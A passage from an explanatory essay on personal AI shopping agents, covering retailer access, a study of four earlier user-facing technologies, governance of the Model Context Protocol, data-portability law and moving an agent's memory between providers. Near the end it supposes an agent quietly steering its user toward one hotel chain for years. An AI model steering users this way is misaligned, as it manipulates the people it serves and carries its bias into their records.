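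Amazon also runs an agent, Buy for Me, that completes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. Those retailers can opt out. Some told The Information that they believed Amazon was using AI to collect their listings, occasionally with out-of-date details. Amazon can say that it respects their refusals, as it asked Meta to respect its own. But its policy requires a small shop to find out about Buy for Me and object, whereas Amazon expects agents to ask before they use its own store.

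Access by private agreement favours large agents. Google can negotiate with Walmart because it brings Walmart customers. A new agent with 20,000 users would have to persuade hundreds of retailers, few of which would gain much from an agreement. Someone who left Muse for such an agent, perhaps because it took no commission, might find that it could buy from fewer shops. An app store could therefore offer many agents, but only a few that work with most of the shops people use.

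### Cleaner inboxes and less say over the filter

*Agentic AI: User Empowerment or Foreclosure?* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) compares four earlier technologies that promised to act for users: spam filters, ad blockers, recommender systems and robo-advisers (programs that manage people's investments). It examines how well each one worked and how well people could challenge the way it worked.

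In the 1990s, volunteers kept public lists of computers that sent spam, and any mail operator could use them. The lists made mistakes, sometimes blocking whole regions, but senders could see the criteria, argue about them in open forums and ask to be removed. Spammers then took over large networks of home computers, which made the lists much less useful. Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo responded with machine-learning filters trained on enormous amounts of private data. These filters made inboxes much better, but senders get no explanation when a message fails to arrive, and the main industry body for email standards restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings. Gamba and colleagues conclude that people's organised power to contest filtering collapsed as their inboxes became cleaner.

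People gain less by leaving a large service when others still use it. A club secretary who dislikes Gmail's filter can move to a small mail provider, but most of the members may still use Gmail, which may now mark the secretary's messages as spam. Similarly, if a person moves to a small agent, shops could treat its requests as suspicious.

Ad blockers kept more of their independence. Volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of addresses that serve advertisements, and anyone who disagreed with it could change their own copy. In 2019 Google announced new restrictions on extensions for its Chrome browser. Extensions could no longer inspect each request and decide whether to block it, but had to give Chrome a limited set of rules in advance. Google did not ban ad blockers, but Chrome could no longer run the public lists in full. Firefox kept the older system, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin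 still works fully there.

Users have never had much say in how recommender systems work. Companies such as YouTube have always controlled the data, the software and the goal the system is built to pursue. In about 2012, YouTube changed that goal from clicks to watch time. A browser extension can hide or reorder videos in the feed, but it has no access to the videos that YouTube considered but left out, just as the user in the Leeds booking never saw fifty-nine of the sixty rooms.

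Robo-advisers developed under existing rules for financial advice, so regulators could at least ask whose interests they served. Audits between 2018 and 2020 nevertheless found that some of the questions customers answered had no effect on their risk rating, and that firms could give people with the same rating very different investments. Defaults also had a strong influence, as investors who had previously held only shares tended to keep the 50% allocation that one platform preset. Formal duties helped people challenge a firm, but the firm could still decide a great deal through details the rules didn't cover.

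Gamba and colleagues use these histories to derive three conditions for people to keep a say. Outsiders must be able to observe enough to judge what the technology does. They need infrastructure that the dominant company doesn't control, so that they can act on what they know. And whoever sets the rules must give people a formal way to challenge them. Early ad blocking met all three conditions. After Chrome's change, people still had the public list and the open arguments about it, but they could no longer apply the list fully unless they changed browser.

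There are other explanations for each of these changes. Google said its new rules were for security and speed, and older extensions did have broad powers that a malicious one could abuse. About 90% of EasyList's blocking rules went unused in typical browsing. Spam filtering may have become too hard for volunteers, and publishing a filter's criteria would help spammers evade it. Gamba and colleagues accept that such explanations can account for particular moments, but argue that they don't explain the pattern across all four cases. They leave open whether cleaner inboxes required the loss of public control.

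The technical explanation seems strongest for spam and weaker for ad blocking, because uBlock Origin remains effective on Firefox, where Chrome's restrictions don't apply. The three conditions are less well supported than the histories, since Gamba and colleagues derived them from the same four cases that illustrate them. Most people with an inbox never took part in arguments about blocklists, and they may well have been glad to give up a say they didn't use for a filter that worked. Losing that say would matter to them later if the filter began to serve somebody else and no one outside the company could show it.

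### Who sets the rules for connecting agents

Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, the shared format through which agents find and use other companies' tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it within months. The protocol helps determine what counts as a tool an agent may use, what personal data the tool can receive, and with whose permission. These technical choices affect what any agent can do for its user, whoever builds it.

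In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier members are Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a member's influence depends on how much it pays. The protocol went from release to an industry-run foundation in only 13 months. By comparison, EasyList ran for five years before the company behind the blocker Adblock Plus began charging large advertisers to let some of their ads through, and volunteers ran spam lists for eight years before the industry formed its closed body.

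The protocol only partly meets the three conditions. Anyone can read it, propose a change and follow the discussion, but only the company running an agent can see which tools the agent called and what data it sent. Anyone can also run their own software with the protocol, but most people use agents hosted by a company, which decides which services the agents may reach. Users have no formal way to challenge decisions, since user groups have no standing and nobody can appeal against a decision on the ground that it harms users.

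Gamba and colleagues may overstate the governing board's power over the protocol itself. The powers they list concern investment, budgets and membership, while technical proposals go through the public process. The protocol also doesn't bind an agent such as Muse when it uses a shop's ordinary web pages through a browser. But each shop that blocks browsing agents makes official connections more important, which gives more influence to whoever writes the rules for those connections.

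They want the foundation to give users' representatives a formal role and a way to contest decisions, and they want outside parties to be able to inspect what agents do. Other internet standards bodies already tell their engineers to put end users first when interests conflict. A seat wouldn't guarantee a consumer group much influence, because the group would face eight of the industry's best-funded companies. Public records of what agents do would probably help more, because outsiders could use them to detect steering without first winning a vote.

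### Rights to move data and to send an agent

No general rule in the European Union, Britain or the United States requires a shop to admit its customers' agents. The closest precedent is in banking, where European and British law requires banks to let authorised payment companies see a customer's account or start a payment if the customer consents. The payment company has to identify itself and answer to a regulator, and the bank can't refuse it access just because it competes with the bank's own app. Similar rules for shopping would address Amazon's complaint that agents hide who they are, but would also add costs that Meta could bear more easily than a start-up.

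The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. This right applies when the first company processes the data by automated means and on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators interpret it to include data that a service has observed, such as a record of purchases, but not what the service has inferred. An agent's user could therefore take away the instruction "never book me a night flight" and a list of past bookings, but not the agent's inference that they will pay extra for a quiet room, although they can usually ask to see it.

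The EU's Digital Markets Act adds stronger duties for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. On services that the European Commission has designated, gatekeepers must give users, and any company a user authorises, free and continuous access to that user's data. Amazon's marketplace is designated, so a European customer's new agent could obtain their order history even if Amazon refused to let the agent shop there. The Commission can also designate virtual assistants, normally once they pass 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These duties don't cover a personal agent's memory until the Commission designates that agent.

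Competition law can fill some gaps. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, while it investigated whether the terms broke the law. Nine months later Meta had the opposite role in a similar dispute, and declined to take its own agent out of Amazon's store.

Britain has kept the European right to move personal data. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets ministers create "smart data" schemes, which can require companies to share a customer's data with an authorised third party and let it act for the customer. These schemes could cover personal agents well, but ministers must first make regulations for each sector. The Competition and Markets Authority can separately impose rules on companies it designates as having strategic market status. It designated Google's search service in October 2025 but left out the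 Gemini assistant.

US federal law gives people no general right to move their personal data. California gives its residents the right to a portable copy of their data, and a Utah law passed in 2025 requires social media companies to let users move their data between services. In banking, the federal consumer-finance regulator issued a rule in 2024 that would let people authorise other companies to use their account data, but reopened the rule in 2025 before any bank had to comply. Muse's first users were Americans, and Europeans could not yet sign up. Most of those first users have weaker rights to take their data elsewhere than Europeans do.

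### Taking three years of memory elsewhere

A legal right to a file doesn't ensure that another agent can use it. Written facts such as "aisle seat" or "Tom is allergic to nuts" are the easiest to move, because a new agent can read them as well as the old one could. Users can also ask their agent to write out everything it remembers and then paste the result into a rival, but they have to rely on the agent they want to leave to give a full account.

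Some systems store memories with lists of numbers that help the model find related material. A different model usually can't use those numbers, so a user who switches agents has to move the original text too, and the new agent has to index it again. Passwords can move through a password manager. Permissions are harder to move, because an airline or email service that has granted access to one company's agent hasn't granted it to another's. Someone with twenty connected services may have to approve twenty new connections and should also cancel the old ones. Unfinished jobs, such as claiming a refund or monitoring ticket prices, can get lost unless both agents describe them in the same way.

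An agent's memory also contains private information about other people. A sister's messages about her divorce may be stored with the user's hotel bookings, and she never agreed to have them sent to a second company. Under European law, moving data mustn't harm other people's rights, but a strict filter could remove useful details, such as a cousin's allergy, along with the messages about the divorce. A sensible export would let the user choose which topics to transfer and exclude private correspondence by default.

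The history may also carry over the old agent's influence. Suppose an agent steered its user towards one hotel chain for three years. A new agent that read the forty resulting bookings would reasonably conclude that the user likes the chain and book it again, so the steering would continue after the user had changed companies. Exported memories would be safer if each entry recorded whether the user had stated a preference, the agent had inferred it, or the agent had made the choice itself. The new agent could then follow the user's stated preferences and treat the forty bookings as weak evidence of what the user likes.
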